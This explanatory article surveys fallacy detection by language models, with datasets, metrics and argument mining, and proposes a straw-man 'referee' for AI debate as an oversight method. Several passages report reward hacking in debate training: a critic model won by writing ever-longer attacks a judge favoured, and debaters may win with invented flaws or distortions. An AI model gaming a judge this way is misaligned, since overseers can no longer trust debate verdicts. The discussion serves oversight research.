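# Automated Detection of Fallacies and Misrepresentation by Language Models

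## What counts as a fallacy, and what a debate referee would do

A fallacy is an argument that looks acceptable but fails a standard that arguments of its kind must meet. Philosophers have catalogued fallacies since Aristotle, and computer scientists now use language models to identify whether a passage contains a fallacy and, if so, which one. A related task is to detect misrepresentation, meaning any false account of a person's statements, a text or a study. The two tasks overlap in the straw man, where someone attacks a distorted version of an opponent's position as if it were the real one.

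Suppose one debater proposes charging drivers to enter a city centre on weekday mornings, because congestion at that hour delays the buses. The other replies that her opponent wants to ban cars from the centre, which would do great harm because shops need deliveries and some disabled people cannot get around without a car.

The second debater misrepresents the first by calling his morning fee a "ban", although everything she says about shops and disabled people may be true, and a ban might well do harm. To detect this, a machine needs the first debater's words as well as the reply. It has to identify the position the reply attributes to him, then decide whether his words commit him to it. It also has to allow for harmless omissions, because a debater who speaks of "a charge on drivers" leaves out the weekday mornings but still describes the plan fairly. And it has to distinguish attribution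 from prediction. If the second debater had said that the fee would rise every year until only the rich could drive, she would have made a forecast about the plan, perhaps a poor one, without attributing that position to him.

### Formal and informal fallacies

Logicians call a fallacy formal when the error is in the form of the argument. For example, "If the fee works, the buses run on time; the buses run on time; so the fee works" is invalid, and it stays invalid whatever sentences replace these. All other fallacies are informal, and to find one a reader has to look at what the words mean, what the parties already accept and what the argument is for. The philosopher Gerald Massey argued in 1981 that even formal fallacies can't be identified just by matching an argument to an invalid form, because the same argument can also fit a valid one.

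The straw man is an informal fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* places it under irrelevant conclusion, the error of proving something other than the point at issue. In its example, one person holds that industrialization causes global warming, and an opponent refutes the claim that industrialization causes all of mankind's ills. The first person never made that broader claim, and refuting it does not refute the narrower one. Both errors also occur in the traffic debate. A machine that reads only the reply will miss them, because the evidence is in an earlier turn.

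Theorists do not agree on what a fallacy is. Many call "an argument that seems valid but is not" the standard definition. It excludes circular arguments, which are valid but which everyone counts as fallacies. It can also wrongly include many good everyday arguments that are not deductively valid, such as taking a competent doctor's word about a rash. The definition above therefore refers more loosely to the standard for arguments of a given kind. Critics also dispute the condition that a fallacy must look acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ralph Johnson objected that appearances vary from one reader to the next and proposed that a mistake should count as a fallacy only if people make it often. Two annotators who start from different definitions will label the same text differently, and their disagreement carries over to a model trained on their labels.

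*Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (Sourati, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2022) divides the task into three stages: deciding whether an argument is fallacious, sorting fallacious arguments into four broad classes, and sorting them more finely into named types such as false dilemma. The first stage is detection, and the other two are classification. A model may detect a fallacy correctly but classify it wrongly, for example by flagging the reply about the car ban as fallacious but labeling it a slippery slope. The scheme also assigns each fallacious argument exactly one type, though turns in real debates will often fit more than one.

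Sourati and colleagues caution that finding a fallacy in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. The morning fee might still be a bad idea, for reasons the second debater never gave.

### Debate as supervision, and where a referee fits

Debate between models is a proposed method for scalable oversight, the problem of how people or weaker models can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game in which two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and each model trains to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal depends on the paper's central claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

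The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration, but can weigh the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to dispute. After training, the model can answer without a debate.

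*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that turned a judge's verdicts into a training signal. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model rather than a person supplies the reward.) One model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and also played a critic who attacked them. A weaker model judged each exchange by voting eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training then pushed the model towards responses that earned higher rewards.

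Training therefore reinforces whatever persuades the judge, fair or not. The rules of the 2018 game strengthen the incentive to argue unfairly, since a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the other side's arguments, and an invented flaw works as well as a real one if the judge believes it. Irving and colleagues recognized the danger of misleading play and suggested telling the judge to punish it whenever the other debater exposes it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. That leaves enforcement to the misrepresented debater, who has to use part of a short turn to say "I never proposed that", and to a judge who is already busy with the question itself.

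A referee would only flag breaches of the rules of argument, leaving the judge to decide which debater wins, so it may flag the side with the better case. In training, a flag could be shown to the judge or directly reduce the offender's reward. Kenton and colleagues used a direct penalty of this kind for length. In early runs, their critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length, so they set a word limit and subtracted a penalty for exceeding it, regardless of who won. A referee could penalise straw men in the same way, although checking for a straw man is far harder than counting words.

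The case for a referee is stronger on some questions than on others. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because its answers can be checked, which let them see when the judge was being fooled. They list value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks where debate would be most useful, because those tasks have no labelled answers. Questions of strategy often have none either. Nobody can look up whether a city ought to charge drivers, and the results come in long after the decision. Irving and colleagues had already thought that someone could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs in a photograph and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

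Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates of this kind. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, and kept the 145 on which their four debaters, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, held the same views when the questions were reworded. Because the questions had no correct answers, they could only count wins, not measure how often the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was right. The wins depended on things that have little to do with merit. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage. Models also won more often when defending what they already believed, although a separate model rated their arguments for the opposite side higher in quality.

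When nobody can check the verdict on a value or strategy question, the score doesn't show whether a debater won by argument or by distortion. A referee can still check the transcript to see whether the second debater described the first one's proposal correctly, which is the main reason to want one for such questions. This check is narrow, though, because a debater who never misquotes anyone can still mislead by selection. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) argues more generally that a debate protocol can secure a correct verdict and locally accurate statements and still leave open which further information the debaters choose to convey.

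### Two norms a referee might enforce

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a paper of October 2026, describes a debate protocol as the rules that constrain the debaters and the instructions for the judge. Argumentation theory offers candidates for such rules. In 1984 the theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst published a code for what they called a critical discussion, an idealised exchange in which two parties try to settle a difference of opinion on its merits. *The Rabbit In The Hat*, a 2002 conference paper on how to justify such rules, counts seventeen in that first version, which the two theorists later recast as ten. On this account, a fallacy is a move that breaks one of the rules, because such a move gets in the way of settling the difference.

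van Eemeren and Garssen (2023), in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, give the current wording. The third rule, the Standpoint Rule, forbids a party to attack a standpoint that the other party has not actually put forward. If the two sides are talking about different proposals, no amount of good reasoning will settle anything between them. Other rules cover nearby offences: one forbids foisting unstated premises on the other party, another forbids passing something off as agreed when it is not, and the tenth forbids deliberate misinterpretation. The word "deliberate" makes that last ban awkward for a referee, who sees a transcript and not a motive. The Standpoint Rule has no such condition. The second debater breaks it whether she misread the proposal or twisted it.

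Ordinary people seem to share many of these standards. In a project that ran from 1996 to 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels asked respondents to rate short dialogues from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Abusive personal attacks averaged 2.91, while similar-looking but legitimate personal criticism averaged 5.29. All of the 24 types of fallacy they tested scored below the midpoint, except one variant of the personal attack. But the tests covered only four of the ten rules, not including the Standpoint Rule, so support for that rule is indirect. The dialogues were also clear textbook cases. When the researchers disguised an abusive attack as a reply to someone posing as an expert, people objected to it less. A straw man is also easy to disguise, because it looks like a paraphrase and debaters constantly have to paraphrase each other.

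The second norm is the principle of charity. In *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, Stevens defines it as a norm for people who argue with each other. Each should interpret the other's argument as offering stronger rather than weaker reasons where the wording and background allow it, even against a first impression. The philosopher Donald Davidson used the same name for a different principle, the assumption of broad agreement without which we could not understand a speaker at all. Two people in an argument cannot simply assume agreement, because they disagree.

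The case for charity is partly about knowledge, because a critic who attacks clumsy wording can miss a good reason behind it. It is also moral, because an arguer who expects others to take her reasons seriously, but does not do the same for them, benefits from effort she does not return. However, a charitable critic can revise an argument so generously that its author no longer recognises it, and people can use demands for charity to silence fair criticism. Stevens recommends first working out why the argument seems strong to the person who made it, and then asking what it could offer from one's own point of view. She does not address arguments that come from AI. The moral case may not apply to two models in training, but the case about knowledge does, because the judge still benefits from hearing each side's best argument.

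Lewiński points out in *The Paradox of Charity* that when an outsider, such as a referee, analyses a dispute, charity to one party easily becomes uncharity to the other. If the first debater had said only that the city should "keep cars out in the mornings", a generous reader could take him to mean a fee, which would make the reply about a ban a straw man. But a reader who was generous to the reply would see it as answering the plain sense of his words. A cautious referee would enforce the Standpoint Rule and use charity sparingly, flagging an attack only when no plausible reading of the earlier turn supports it. This referee would miss some real distortions in order to accuse fewer innocent debaters.

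### Measuring the referee

The value of that trade-off depends on how many errors of each kind a referee makes. Suppose people have labelled 100 debate turns, 20 of them as straw men, and the referee then checks the same turns.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw man | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Fair turn | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Four measures follow from the table.

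- Recall is the share of real offences that the referee flags: 16 of 20, or 0.80.
- Precision is the share of flags that are deserved: 16 of 28, or 0.57.
- The false-positive rate is the share of fair turns that the referee wrongly flags: 12 of 80, or 0.15.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.57 × 0.80 / (0.57 + 0.80), or 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low when either one is low. A referee that flagged all 100 turns would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.20. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.60, while F1 would be 0.33.

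Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse. The referee in the table has a false-positive rate of 0.15, but 12 of its 28 accusations are false, so its precision is only 0.57. Precision also depends on the share of offences in the test set, and a precision figure means little without it. If only 5 turns in 100 were straw men and the referee kept the same recall and false-positive rate, it would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag about 14 fair turns, and its precision would drop to roughly 0.22.

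Accuracy, the share of all turns that the referee gets right, is 0.84 here, but a referee that never flagged anything would score 0.80. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) scores judges by macro F1 instead, because accuracy favours a judge that gives the same verdict every time. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The referee in the table has an F1 of 0.89 on the fair turns and a macro F1 of 0.78, compared with a macro F1 of 0.44 for a referee that never flags.

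None of these scores shows which error does more damage in training. For the judges that Elasky and colleagues studied, a false positive meant endorsing a wrong answer, which teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withheld reward from a good answer. For a referee, a positive is an accusation, so the effects are reversed. A debater keeps the reward for a straw man that the referee misses, but is punished for fair criticism that the referee wrongly flags. A model punished this way often enough could learn that the safest course is to avoid describing the other side's position at all.

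## Choosing the list of fallacies and the labelled data

All of these measures compare a referee's flags with labels that people assigned, so a builder has to decide which fallacies to include and whose judgement counts when readers disagree. Researchers have published more than a dozen labelled datasets since 2017, which a builder can use as a starting point. But they made these datasets for other purposes, such as teaching students or studying propaganda, and most contain few or no straw men.

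### The main datasets

Argotario (2017) comes from an educational game. Each item is a question with an answer, and the label records which of five fallacies the answer commits, if any.

Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) used news articles in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, part of a series of competitions in which teams test language systems on the same data. In 536 articles, professional annotators marked the passages that used propaganda techniques. Two annotators read each article separately, then met with a third person to settle the doubtful cases. Some of the techniques, such as repetition and slogans, are not arguments.

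Sahai, Balalau and Horincar (2021) collected Reddit comments, and crowd workers checked each one for a single named fallacy. A comment counts as free of fallacies if the workers did not find that one, although it may contain another.

LOGIC, which Jin and colleagues released in 2022, draws on educational websites such as Quizziz and study.com, according to *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023). *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) describes LOGIC's examples as short statements and brief dialogues, written in simple sentences for teaching. LOGIC has no sound arguments, so *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) took some from another dataset to test detection. CoCoLoFa (2024) has both fallacious and sound arguments. Crowd workers wrote them as comments on news articles, with help from a language model, and included particular fallacies when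 asked.

For *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) merged four earlier collections: the Reddit comments, LOGIC, a news propaganda corpus and a corpus of US presidential debates. They then discarded the old labels and relabelled 200 of the 9,745 texts themselves. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) introduced FAINA, a set of Italian Twitter posts about migration, climate change and public health.

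| Dataset | Source | Unit labelled | Size | Types | "No fallacy" class | Straw man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario (2017) | Game, English version | Answer to a question | 909 fallacious answers | 5 | Yes | No |
| SemEval-2020 | News articles | Passage | 8,981 passages | 14 | No, but text can stay unmarked | Merged with two other types |
| Sahai and colleagues (2021) | Reddit | Passage | 1,708 fallacies | 8 | Yes | No |
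| LOGIC (2022) | Quiz websites | Short text | 2,449 texts | 13 | No | As "fallacy of extension"; about 106 in one portion |
| MAFALDA (2023) | Four earlier datasets | One or more sentences | 200 texts | 23 | Yes, 63 texts | 13 passages |
| CoCoLoFa (2024) | Comments written by crowd workers | Comment | 7,706 comments | 8 | Yes | No |
| FAINA (2025) | Italian Twitter posts | Passage | 11,064 passages in 1,440 posts | 20 | No, but posts can stay unmarked | 109 passages |

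The dataset sizes are not directly comparable, because FAINA's total includes the labels of two annotators who read the same posts. Each marked about 5,500 passages.

### Where the straw men are

CoCoLoFa and the Touché 2026 shared task, a competition in fallacy detection, use the same eight types of fallacy, which do not include the straw man. A model trained on those types could only label the reply about a car ban as another fallacy, perhaps a slippery slope, or as sound. The presidential debates are the closest match to a referee's work, but their labels do not include the straw man either.

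The SemEval annotators did look for straw men, as one of 18 techniques, but some techniques were so rare that the organisers feared systems could not learn them. Da San Martino and colleagues therefore merged the straw man with the red herring (an irrelevant distraction) and whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy), on the grounds that all three draw attention away from the actual argument. Merging them may be sensible in a study of propaganda, but it makes the class useless to a referee. If the second debater had replied "You drive to work yourself", she would have changed the subject without misdescribing the morning fee, yet her reply would get the same label as a straw man.

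The class in LOGIC closest to the straw man is the "fallacy of extension", which *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) defines as attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim. This covers turning a fee into a ban, but it is narrower than the straw man as defined earlier, because a debater can also distort a position by weakening it or swapping in a different claim. The same paper gives statistics for the class only as percentages. They are consistent with a total of 106 examples, which would be about 6% of LOGIC's 1,807 training texts if the paper used that portion.

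Helwe and colleagues found 13 straw men in their 200 texts, none of which had previously carried that label. They also marked 20 appeals to ridicule, which they formally define as making a claim look ridiculous by misrepresenting it. For example, someone might answer a plan to halve carbon emissions by asking whether we should all stop breathing. A referee would probably want to flag many of these appeals too. In FAINA, 109 passages, or about 1% of the total, are labelled as straw men.

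The few straw men in these datasets are also unusually easy to check. Da San Martino and colleagues only included techniques that a reader can judge from the article alone. In their example of a straw man, the writer quotes someone's advice to take a claim seriously but "with a large grain of salt", then says this really means not believing it, so the reader can see both the original and the distortion. MAFALDA's Reddit texts include the post title and, where available, the previous post, which the annotator can use for comparison. But FAINA consists of single posts, so if a post attacks a politician's view, the politician's own words are often somewhere else, and an annotator who doesn't already know them has to guess. A model trained on such labels may learn how attacks on a caricature are usually worded without learning to check whether the original view was distorted.

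### Why annotators disagree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when annotators agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. For two annotators the common choice is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each flag 20 of 100 debate turns as straw men, and 12 of these turns are the same. Both leave 72 turns unflagged, so they agree on 84. If they had each flagged 20 turns at random, their expected agreement would have been 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.5. Scoring one person against the other gives a precision and recall of 12 in 20, and so an F1 of 0.60. A detector that reached 0.60 against one person's labels would do as well as the other person.

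Annotators often agree about this much on real fallacy labels. Helwe and colleagues report that Sahai's annotators reached an average kappa of 0.515, ranging from 0.38 to 0.64 depending on the fallacy. On the presidential debates, a similar coefficient ranged from 0.46 to 0.60. Annotators who looked only for personal attacks in an online forum reached a kappa of 0.79, but they agreed poorly on the kind of attack.

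Helwe and colleagues give several reasons why careful readers differ.

- More than one label can be right. If someone argues that a candidate will win the next primary because he won the last one, he may be treating two unrelated events as cause and effect, or he may be naming one real cause and ignoring the others.
- Readers fill in different unstated claims. "Are you for America? Vote for me" is a false dilemma only if the reader hears "or else you are against it".
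- They have different thresholds for how much fear or insult is too much.
- They know different things. "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19" sounds like fair advice until the reader learns that the virus does not spread by way of surfaces.

The datasets also differ in what they count as a fallacy. MAFALDA defines a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion, so an insult or slogan counts only when it serves as a premise, as in "You are stupid, so you must be wrong". About a third of FAINA's labels are for loaded language or name calling, and many of these would not count as fallacies under MAFALDA's definition. MAFALDA does not follow its own definition strictly, since it lists circular reasoning, an argument whose premises do entail its conclusion.

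Long discussion removes only some of the disagreement. FAINA's two annotators labelled the posts in five rounds. After each round they compared their labels and corrected slips, but kept real differences of interpretation. The work took about 380 hours. Their final agreement, measured with a coefficient designed for overlapping passages, was 0.62 on where the fallacies were and 0.54 on which fallacies they were. Most of the disagreement, then, was about where a fallacy begins and ends, or whether there was one at all. They agreed least about cherry picking, at 0.34, perhaps because that label depends on evidence missing from the post. Agreement on the straw man was close to average, at 0.56.

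Even when the type of fallacy is known, people differ about how the argument goes wrong. *Flee the Flaw* (2024) reports an agreement of 0.54 when annotators filled in templates to describe the faulty reasoning in 400 arguments from LOGIC. The task covered only four types of fallacy, not including the straw man.

### Accepting more than one answer

Most dataset builders settle disagreements by voting or discussion and keep a single label, so a model that gives another defensible answer is marked wrong. Helwe and colleagues avoid this by attaching a set of acceptable labels to each passage, and any label in the set earns full credit. They discussed every fallacious passage together and recorded alternatives when they could not agree on one label, which left 65 passages with at least two labels.

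Their scoring also gives credit for finding part of a passage. Each comparison between a predicted passage and a marked one produces a score:

score = (length of the overlap / length of the passage) × (1 if the label is acceptable, otherwise 0)

Precision uses the length of the predicted passage, and recall uses the length of the marked passage. The scorer takes the best match for each passage and averages the results.

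Suppose the second debater in the traffic debate replies in four equally long sentences: "My opponent wants to ban every car. What next, a ban on shoes? I asked two shopkeepers and both hate the plan. Nobody in this city wants it." The annotators mark the first two sentences as one passage and accept either straw man or appeal to ridicule as its label. They mark the last two as a hasty generalization. A model labels the first sentence a straw man and the last two an appeal to popular opinion.

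- Precision: the straw man prediction lies entirely inside the marked passage and has an acceptable label, so it scores 1. The other prediction has the wrong label and scores 0. The average is 0.50.
- Recall: the model found one of the two sentences in the first passage, which scores 0.5, and earned nothing for the second. The average is 0.25.
- F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33.

If the model had called the first sentence an appeal to ridicule, its score would have been the same. If the annotators had accepted only "straw man", that answer would have reduced the score to zero.

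Annotators can also include "no fallacy" among the acceptable labels, which makes a passage optional and excludes it from recall. If the sentences about the shopkeepers were optional, the model's recall and F1 would both rise to 0.50, though it would still lose precision for labelling them wrongly. This suits a cautious referee, which isn't penalised for flagging nothing where reasonable people disagree.

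The scoring rules also reward a model that never flags anything. If a text has no fallacies and the model marks none, both precision and recall are 1. MAFALDA has 63 fallacy-free texts out of 200, so this model would get an average F1 of at least 0.315 if the scorer calculates F1 for each text and then takes the mean. The published figures suggest that it does, since GPT-3.5's average F1 is lower than the F1 calculated from its average precision and recall. On the hardest version of the task, a model that flagged nothing would have beaten every model in the study.

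Helwe and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and 12 open models in 2023 without giving them any worked examples. They scored each answer at three levels: whether a passage is fallacious, whether the fallacy is one of emotion, logic or credibility, and which of the 23 types it is. Four volunteers did the same task on 20 of the texts. These are the F1 scores:

| | Fallacious or not | Three groups | 23 types |
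|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all 200 texts | 0.627 | 0.201 | 0.138 |
| GPT-3.5, the 20 texts | 0.338 | 0.095 | 0.034 |
| Volunteers, the same 20 texts | 0.749 | 0.352 | 0.186 |

The paper's main table compares the volunteers' scores on 20 texts with GPT-3.5's scores on all 200, which makes the gap look small. On the same 20 texts, the volunteers did far better than GPT-3.5. The models tested are now long out of date, but the human scores still matter. At the finest level, people averaged only 0.186, even though some spent up to four hours on the 20 texts. Helwe and colleagues had marked three straw men in the sample. One volunteer marked two, another marked five, and the other two marked none.

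Helwe and colleagues defend their labels by showing that the volunteers agreed with those labels more than with each other. When one volunteer's labels served as the answer key, the others scored at most 0.144 on average. Part of the difference may arise because Helwe and colleagues' answer key allows alternatives, which makes it easier to match. Helwe and colleagues also warn against using models to flag text as fallacious without a person checking the result.

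### Keeping both annotators' labels

Ramponi and colleagues handle disagreement differently. FAINA keeps each annotator's labels separate, and the scorer compares a system's labels with each set and averages the two results. In one post about an American study of a fast-spreading mutation, both annotators found an appeal to authority and vagueness. The first also found a hasty generalization and a claim without support, while the second found an attempt to cast doubt. A system that copied the first annotator's four labels would score an F1 of 1 against the first annotator and 0.57 against the second. Because a single set of labels can't match both annotators, a system can get a perfect score only by predicting each annotator's labels separately, as the baseline systems trained by Ramponi and colleagues do.

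Keeping each annotator's labels separate is useful for a referee. A flag is safer when both annotators call a turn a straw man than when only one does, and a builder can test the referee on each of these groups. MAFALDA's labels record which answers are defensible, but not how many people would choose each one. FAINA has only two annotators, though, so a label that only one of them chose could be an unusual reading or one that half of all readers would share.

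*FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a competition that used the FAINA dataset. Teams had 1,152 posts for training and 288 for testing. One task was to name the fallacies in each post, and a harder one was to also mark the passages where they occur. Seven teams submitted 25 sets of predictions.

The table gives results for the leading systems and for the team that did best on straw men. Micro F1 pools all the decisions before calculating precision and recall, so the common types affect it most. In the passage scores, a system gets credit only if it names the exact type of fallacy.

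| Task | Team and model | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Straw man F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post | TiGRO, AlBERTo | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Post | UNICA, an OpenAI model (GPT-5 series) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Post | RBG-AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Passage | TiGRO, mmBERT | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Passage | PuDy, UmBERTo | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Passage | RBG-AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

AlBERTo, mmBERT and UmBERTo are encoders, relatively small models that represent text numerically rather than generate it. The teams that trained them on the labelled posts led on micro F1 in both tasks. UNICA instead showed a general-purpose OpenAI model some similar posts as examples, and came fourth on micro F1 but first on macro F1 because it did better on several rare types. PuDy won the official ranking for passages with 0.51, and TiGRO scored 0.45. That ranking used a softer rule that gives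 half credit for predicting the broader category of the correct fallacy.

None of the five best entries in the post task correctly identified a straw man, and in the passage task only RBG-AI's entries found any. The systems may have had too few examples to learn from, since each annotator marked about 55 straw men in the whole dataset, which leaves roughly 44 for training. Length may also have been a problem. Straw men are the longest fallacies in FAINA, at 36 words and symbols on average, and PuDy's system could only consider passages of up to 20. The test is also small, with perhaps 11 straw men per annotator, so one or two correct answers would have changed the scores noticeably. The newest model that Ramponi and Tonelli name is GPT-5.1, so the results don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

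The best system's micro F1 of 0.56 is pooled across all the fallacies, so it doesn't show how well the system detects straw men. A builder who needs to detect a particular fallacy should check the score for that fallacy before choosing a system.

### A short list or a long one

The main reason to use a short list is to get enough reliable examples of each fallacy. Ramponi and colleagues began with 41 fallacies from earlier work, tried them on 15% of their posts, and merged similar ones until 20 were left. Helwe and colleagues mention a list of 232, which they consider too long for anyone to use. A longer list also spreads the same examples over more classes. MAFALDA has only one example of an appeal to pity, which is too few to estimate a model's accuracy on that fallacy.

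Scores fall as the list of fallacies gets longer. On FAINA, the best system that Ramponi and colleagues trained had an F1 of 0.77 when it sorted the fallacies in a post into three broad categories, and 0.44 when it used all 20 types. Both results are from 2025, and the system was built on AlBERTo, an Italian language model from 2019. Sorting into three categories is an easier task, so the higher score does not mean that the system understood the posts better.

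Broad classes can also be hard to interpret. According to *Beyond Logical Forms*, LOGIC's "intentional fallacy" includes shifting the burden of proof, moving the goalposts and redefining a group to exclude counterexamples. A debater accused of an intentional fallacy would not know what to correct. When Sourati and colleagues sorted LOGIC's 13 types into four broader classes, they left out intentional fallacy and two other types because most examples of these types did not clearly fit a single class. Helwe and colleagues dropped the red herring for a similar reason and replaced it with more specific types.

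Another advantage of a long list is that a builder can merge narrow labels later but can't split broad ones without rereading the texts. The SemEval organisers could reduce 18 techniques to 14 this way, but someone with only the merged labels can't tell which examples were straw men. It therefore makes sense for annotators to use fairly specific labels, and for the builder to combine them later if there are too few examples of each.

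A referee that enforces only the Standpoint Rule could use a single label for any attack on a position the other side did not take. Annotators would not have to decide whether a distortion was a straw man or an appeal to ridicule. The high agreement on personal attacks suggests that looking for one thing helps, though an insult, unlike most straw men, can be recognized from the text alone. The referee's builder would still have to collect most of the examples, because LOGIC, MAFALDA and FAINA together have only a few hundred, and many of those lack the opponent's original words.

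## Breaking an argument into claims, reasons and patterns

A debater's turn usually contains several claims and the reasons for them, and only one of these may be faulty. Some systems therefore split a turn into these parts before judging it. Computer scientists call this argument mining, which ArgMining's *The 13th Workshop on Argument Mining and Reasoning* (2026) defines as the automatic identification of structures such as premises, conclusions and inference schemes.

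Suppose the first debater in the traffic debate opens with this: "I have cycled in this city for years. We should charge drivers to enter the centre on weekday mornings. Congestion at that hour delays the buses. Dr Lund, a transport engineer, says a morning charge would cut those delays." A system would break this argument down in four steps.

1. Find the argumentative sentences. The remark about cycling gives no reason for anything, unless a reader hears it as a claim to know the roads, so the system drops it.
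2. Separate claims from reasons. The proposal to charge drivers is the claim, and the sentences about congestion and Dr Lund are reasons.
3. Link them. Both reasons support the proposal, one by describing a problem and the other by predicting that the charge would ease it.
4. Name the argumentation scheme. The sentence about Dr Lund is an appeal to expert opinion.

### Schemes and their critical questions

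The philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors catalogued more than sixty argumentation schemes, which are reusable patterns of everyday reasoning. Each scheme has a set of critical questions that an argument of that pattern must withstand. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) evaluates arguments from expert opinion using the scheme for them and its questions. The scheme's premises are that a source is an expert in some field and that the source asserts something within that field. Its conclusion is that the assertion is plausibly true.

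*Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists Walton's six questions for this scheme. The right-hand column applies them to Dr Lund.

| Question | In the traffic debate |
|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is Lund as an expert? |
| Field | Does Lund work on road charging, or on bridges? |
| Opinion | What did Lund say, and does it imply that a morning charge would cut delays? |
| Trustworthiness | Is Lund personally reliable, or on the payroll of the firm that would run the charge? |
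| Consistency | Do other transport experts agree? |
| Backup evidence | Does Lund's statement rest on evidence? |

When an opponent asks one of these questions, the debater who cited Lund has to answer it before the argument counts again.

In a slippery slope argument, an opponent of some first step says it would lead through a chain of further steps to a terrible outcome, and concludes that nobody should take it. The second debater would be using this pattern if she said that the morning fee would rise every year until only the rich could drive. Walton tests such arguments by asking which steps in the chain the arguer has stated, which others the chain needs, and where its weakest link is. The second debater would still need to explain why the council would keep voting for increases. If the plan included an automatic rise of 20% a year, she would have a good answer, and an argument with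 the same pattern might be sound.

A fallacy can then be defined as an argument that fails one of its scheme's critical questions in a characteristic way. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, give the example of a climate argument that passes when it cites a named climatologist but fails the question about expertise when it cites a talk-show host. (They also report that detectors tend to recognise the scheme rather than the error.) Annotators can use the definition to decide what to check, but it suits some fallacies better than others. Singh and colleagues could match five of the eight fallacy types in CoCoLoFa directly to a scheme and a question, while false dilemma, appeal to nature and appeal to worse problems fitted less well.

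The straw man is also awkward, because the fault is in how one party reports another's position rather than in a pattern of inference. The nearest check is the opinion question, which is about what the expert really said. A referee could similarly ask what the first debater said that commits him to a ban.

The transcript contains the answer to that question, but not to most of the others. Even on the simplest reading of Walton considered in *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments*, a checker has to know who is an expert in which field and what they have said. A checker that reads only the debate can't tell, for example, whether Dr Lund works on roads or bridges.

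### The logical structure tree

*Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* describes a 2024 method that uses much less theory. The method builds on the observation that fallacies often use a connecting word to signal a relation the content does not support. For example, "therefore" may suggest that vaccinations caused a rise in flu cases when the text shows only that the rise came afterwards.

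The method uses a list of connecting words for ten relations, such as cause, condition and contrast. A program parses the grammar of the text, searches down from the top of the parse for a listed word, and makes the first one it finds the root of a tree. The words on either side become the two branches, and the program repeats the search inside each branch. The finished tree can go into a model's prompt as a table, where each row has the left part, the connecting word and the right part. A model can also train on a numerical version of the tree.

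With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 detected fallacies in Argotario with an F1 of 0.25. Instructing it to work out the logical structure first raised F1 to 0.75, and from 0.24 to 0.68 on the Reddit comments. These gains came mainly from flagging far more text. On Argotario, recall rose from 0.15 to 0.76 while precision fell from 0.93 to 0.75. The published scores imply that about 181 of the 267 test answers were fallacious. On that basis, the model wrongly flagged about 2 of the 86 sound answers with the plain prompt and about 46 with the structured one. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.81, higher than either prompt achieved.

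The same problem affects the best results on a set of climate articles. Llama-2 and Flan-T5, both trained with the tree, had perfect recall, and their precision and accuracy were both 0.69, which is only possible if they flagged every item.

The tree was more useful for classification. With it, Llama-2's macro F1 on LOGIC rose from 0.63 to 0.70, and its F1 on the fallacy of extension, the class closest to the straw man, rose from 0.60 to 0.72. This may be because, in the paper's data, fallacious and sound texts use the ten relations in similar proportions, but individual fallacies differ. False dilemmas, for example, rely more on words like "or".

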